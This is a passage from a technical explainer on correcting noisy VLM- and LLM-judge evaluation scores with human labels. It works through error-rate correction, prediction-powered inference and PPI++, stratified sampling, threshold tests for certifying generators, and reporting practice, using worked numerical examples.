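A corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because people have checked only a few pictures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of pictures that only the VLM has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that people found incorrect and correct. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate.

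Suppose the VLM marks 5,000 of generator A's pictures and people check another 200, finding 133 correct and 67 incorrect. The three terms in the square brackets are then about 0.00004, 0.00035 and 0.00030. Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0019 and a margin of 8.6 points either way. More VLM labels would barely help, since the first term is already tiny. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.5 points, so the researcher would do better to use only those.

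Lee and colleagues worked out when a VLM's labels can make the corrected score more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, however many pictures the VLM labels. When both are 0.9, the correction helps for true scores between about 17% and 83%. None of seven language-model judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition on a set of chatbot comparisons, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier set.

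### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that avoids the division. Let f be the model's label and Y the human one. The estimate, usually shortened to PPI, is

θ = (average of f over n images) + (average of Y − f over m images)

where people have labelled only the m images. The method needs no assumption about how the VLM errs, and it works for ratings as well as yes/no labels.

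In a simplified version of the previous section's example, a researcher has 5,000 street photographs, 300 of which people have rated "safe" or "unsafe". One vision model matches the VLM's label on 72% of the other 4,700. On the 300 rated photographs, it matches the VLM on 219 (73%) and people on 198 (66%). Subtracting this 7-point gap from 72% gives a corrected score of 65%.

The variance is

Var(f − Y)/m + Var(f)/n

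In the example, f is 1 when the vision model matches the VLM, and Y is 1 when it matches people, so f and Y differ wherever the VLM and people disagree about the photograph. If they disagree on 61 of the 300 photographs, the margin is 5.2 points. The human ratings alone give 5.4, so the 4,700 model labels barely narrow it. If they disagree on only 29, with the same average gap between f and Y, the margin falls to 3.7 points. Reaching that margin with human ratings alone would take about 640 photographs.

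Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is more precise than using the m human labels alone when its variance is smaller than Var(Y)/m. With a very large number of model labels, this requires the correlation between the model labels f and the human labels Y to exceed SD(f)/(2·SD(Y)). If both sets of labels have the same standard deviation, the correlation must be above 0.5.

A labelling model can fall short of that, in which case plain PPI is worse than ignoring it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ, on the model's labels:

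θ = (average of Y over m images) + λ × (average of f over n images − average of f over m images)

A weight of 0 uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The method chooses the weight that minimizes the variance. The table applies the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, to generators A and B, with 5,000 VLM labels and 200 human labels for each.

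| Method | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| VLM's labels, uncorrected | 70.0% ± 1.3 | 70.0% ± 1.3 |
| Corrected by error rates | 66.7% ± 8.6 | 50.0% ± 14.6 |
| Human labels alone | 66.7% ± 6.5 | 50.0% ± 6.9 |
| PPI | 66.7% ± 5.8 | 50.0% ± 7.2 |
| PPI++ | 66.7% ± 5.2 | 50.0% ± 6.3 |

The uncorrected scores have the narrowest intervals, and both intervals miss the truth. PPI++ has the smallest margin of the corrected scores. Matching it with human labels alone would take about 316 labels for A and 245 for B, compared with the 200 that people supplied. In practice the gain is a little smaller because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI is always more precise than correction by error rates, and that for yes/no labels no method can beat PPI++ without further assumptions.

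With many model labels, PPI++ makes m human labels about as informative as m / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between f and Y. A correlation of 0.5 increases the effective human sample by a third, 0.7 doubles it, and 0.9 multiplies it by five. A small pilot to estimate ρ can therefore show whether the VLM is worth using. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), which applies a closely related method to text, reports that such a pilot correctly predicted how many human labels the method would save.

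### Image classifiers and image generators

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested PPI on five image classifiers of different sizes. They kept the human labels for a small random part of ImageNet's validation set and hid the rest, so they could compare each estimate with the accuracy on the full set. In place of a VLM's labels they used each classifier's own confidence, which would be circular without a correction. With the correction, the human sample was as informative as one about 50% larger, and PPI++ ranked the five classifiers much more accurately than the human labels alone.

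Bhatnagar's figures suggest that PPI might reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate image generators. If the VLM had also judged pictures for a very large number of new prompts, each human label would have counted as about 2.2 labels for the pictures from the extra training and 1.6 for the best-of-16 pictures. This would help because even with 796 human labels, the interval for the difference between the two methods was wide, from 0.8 to 10.3 points.

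Correcting scores takes less human labelling when models are tested on existing photographs than when they generate images. The human labels for 300 street photographs work for every vision model in the comparison, because a program can mark any model's answers against both the human labels and the VLM's. Each model therefore gets its own correction, which also covers errors it shares with the VLM. Each image generator produces new pictures, so people have to label a sample from each one.

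### When the human sample differs from the rest

PPI assumes that the human-labelled images are a random draw from the images being scored. Correction by error rates remains valid even if the human sample contains a different share of correct outputs, as long as the VLM's error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

Suppose a generator's true score is 50%, but 75% of the pictures in the human sample are correct. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the VLM passes 60% of all the pictures and 75% of the sample. The human and VLM pass rates in the sample are therefore equal, so PPI leaves the score at 60%. Correcting for the VLM's error rates instead gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%.

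The assumption about error rates can fail, as the best-of-16 pictures show, so a random sample is safer. A researcher who samples more heavily from some categories, such as parks and underpasses, can correct the score within each category and then weight the results by the categories' real sizes. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) found in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* that dividing the data this way can make estimates considerably more precise than plain PPI.

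### Testing against a threshold

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for deciding whether a model is good enough to release. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above a limit, and certifies the model only if the evidence rules that out with a 5% risk of error. The example below uses invented numbers for a generator that must fail on fewer than 25% of prompts.

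1. People label 100 of the generator's pictures and find 20 failures. The VLM flags 14 of those 20 (70%) and 4 of the other 80 (5%).
2. If the generator failed on exactly 25% of prompts, the VLM would flag 0.05 + (0.70 − 0.05) × 0.25, or 21.25% of its pictures.
3. The researcher lowers that figure to allow for chance, including the uncertainty in the 70% and the 5%. Here the allowance is 5.2 points.
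4. The VLM judges 10,000 more pictures. The generator passes only if the VLM flags fewer than 16.0% of them.

The VLM would flag only about 23% of the pictures from a generator that actually failed on 28% of prompts, so comparing the VLM's figure directly with the 25% limit could have made such a generator look acceptable.

The test is also hard to pass. Flagging 16.0% corresponds to a true failure rate of about 17%, whereas with the 100 human labels alone, a generator would pass with an observed rate of up to 17.9%. Adding the VLM's 10,000 judgements has therefore made certification slightly harder. If the VLM had caught 19 of the 20 failures, a true rate of about 21% would have been low enough to pass, and using the VLM would have helped. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition for this, which depends on the two error rates, the limit and the model's true failure rate.

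They tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, which are all text tasks. It kept false certification near 5%, and with accurate judges it recognised good models more often than human labels alone did. Tests based on PPI usually did better still. No practical method matched a version given the judge's true error rates. They call this shortfall the "Oracle Gap", and only more human labels or prior knowledge of the error rates can narrow it. Feng and colleagues accept lower power than PPI because their test estimates the judges' error rates, which help in choosing a judge. Their guarantee is approximate and may fail with only a handful of human labels, since the proof relies on errors that shrink as the samples grow.

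### Reporting a corrected score

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judge-based scores has seven points, most of which apply unchanged to images. A report should state whether the scores are raw or corrected and by which method, how many human labels the correction used, and whether the scored models shared those labels. It should give confidence intervals and say which sources of variation they cover, such as the choice of images or repeated runs of the judge. It should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and, when comparing models, the difference in J between them. Comparing two models is harder than scoring one, so the difference between their scores needs its own interval, calculated from the same images for both.

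Finally, evaluators should weaken their claim when these figures look bad. Fiedler ran the biology comparison with two graders and two human sample sizes. PPI++ got the direction right in all four cases but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. Picking whichever method gives the most agreeable answer would be another form of tuning on the result.

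### Errors that no correction removes

The human sample has to include outputs that the VLM rejected. In an early check, Bhatnagar had people look at 50 pictures that two automatic judges had both passed, and all 50 were correct. That check could not show that the judges also rejected 22% of the correct best-of-16 pictures and 13% of the correct pictures from the extra training. This difference in rejection rates exaggerated the gap between the two methods.

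Human labels also contain errors. Suppose people mislabel a random 5% of images on a yes/no question. A vision model that is right on 80% of images will match their labels on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%, and the corrected score will approach 77%, not 80%, as the researcher adds images. More raters per image would reduce this error. A subjective attribute may have no correct label apart from the raters' judgments, and in that case the corrected score estimates the result of having these raters label every image. The usual confidence interval accounts for chance in which images were sampled, but not in which raters took part.

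Correction doesn't fix a vague question either. If half the raters take "well made" to mean sharp and the other half take it to mean well composed, PPI will estimate agreement with a mixture of the two readings, and a large set of model labels may make the interval reassuringly narrow. If Valjakka and colleagues had given their annotators the same badly worded criterion as the language models, the two sets of labels might have agreed closely, making the correction close to zero.
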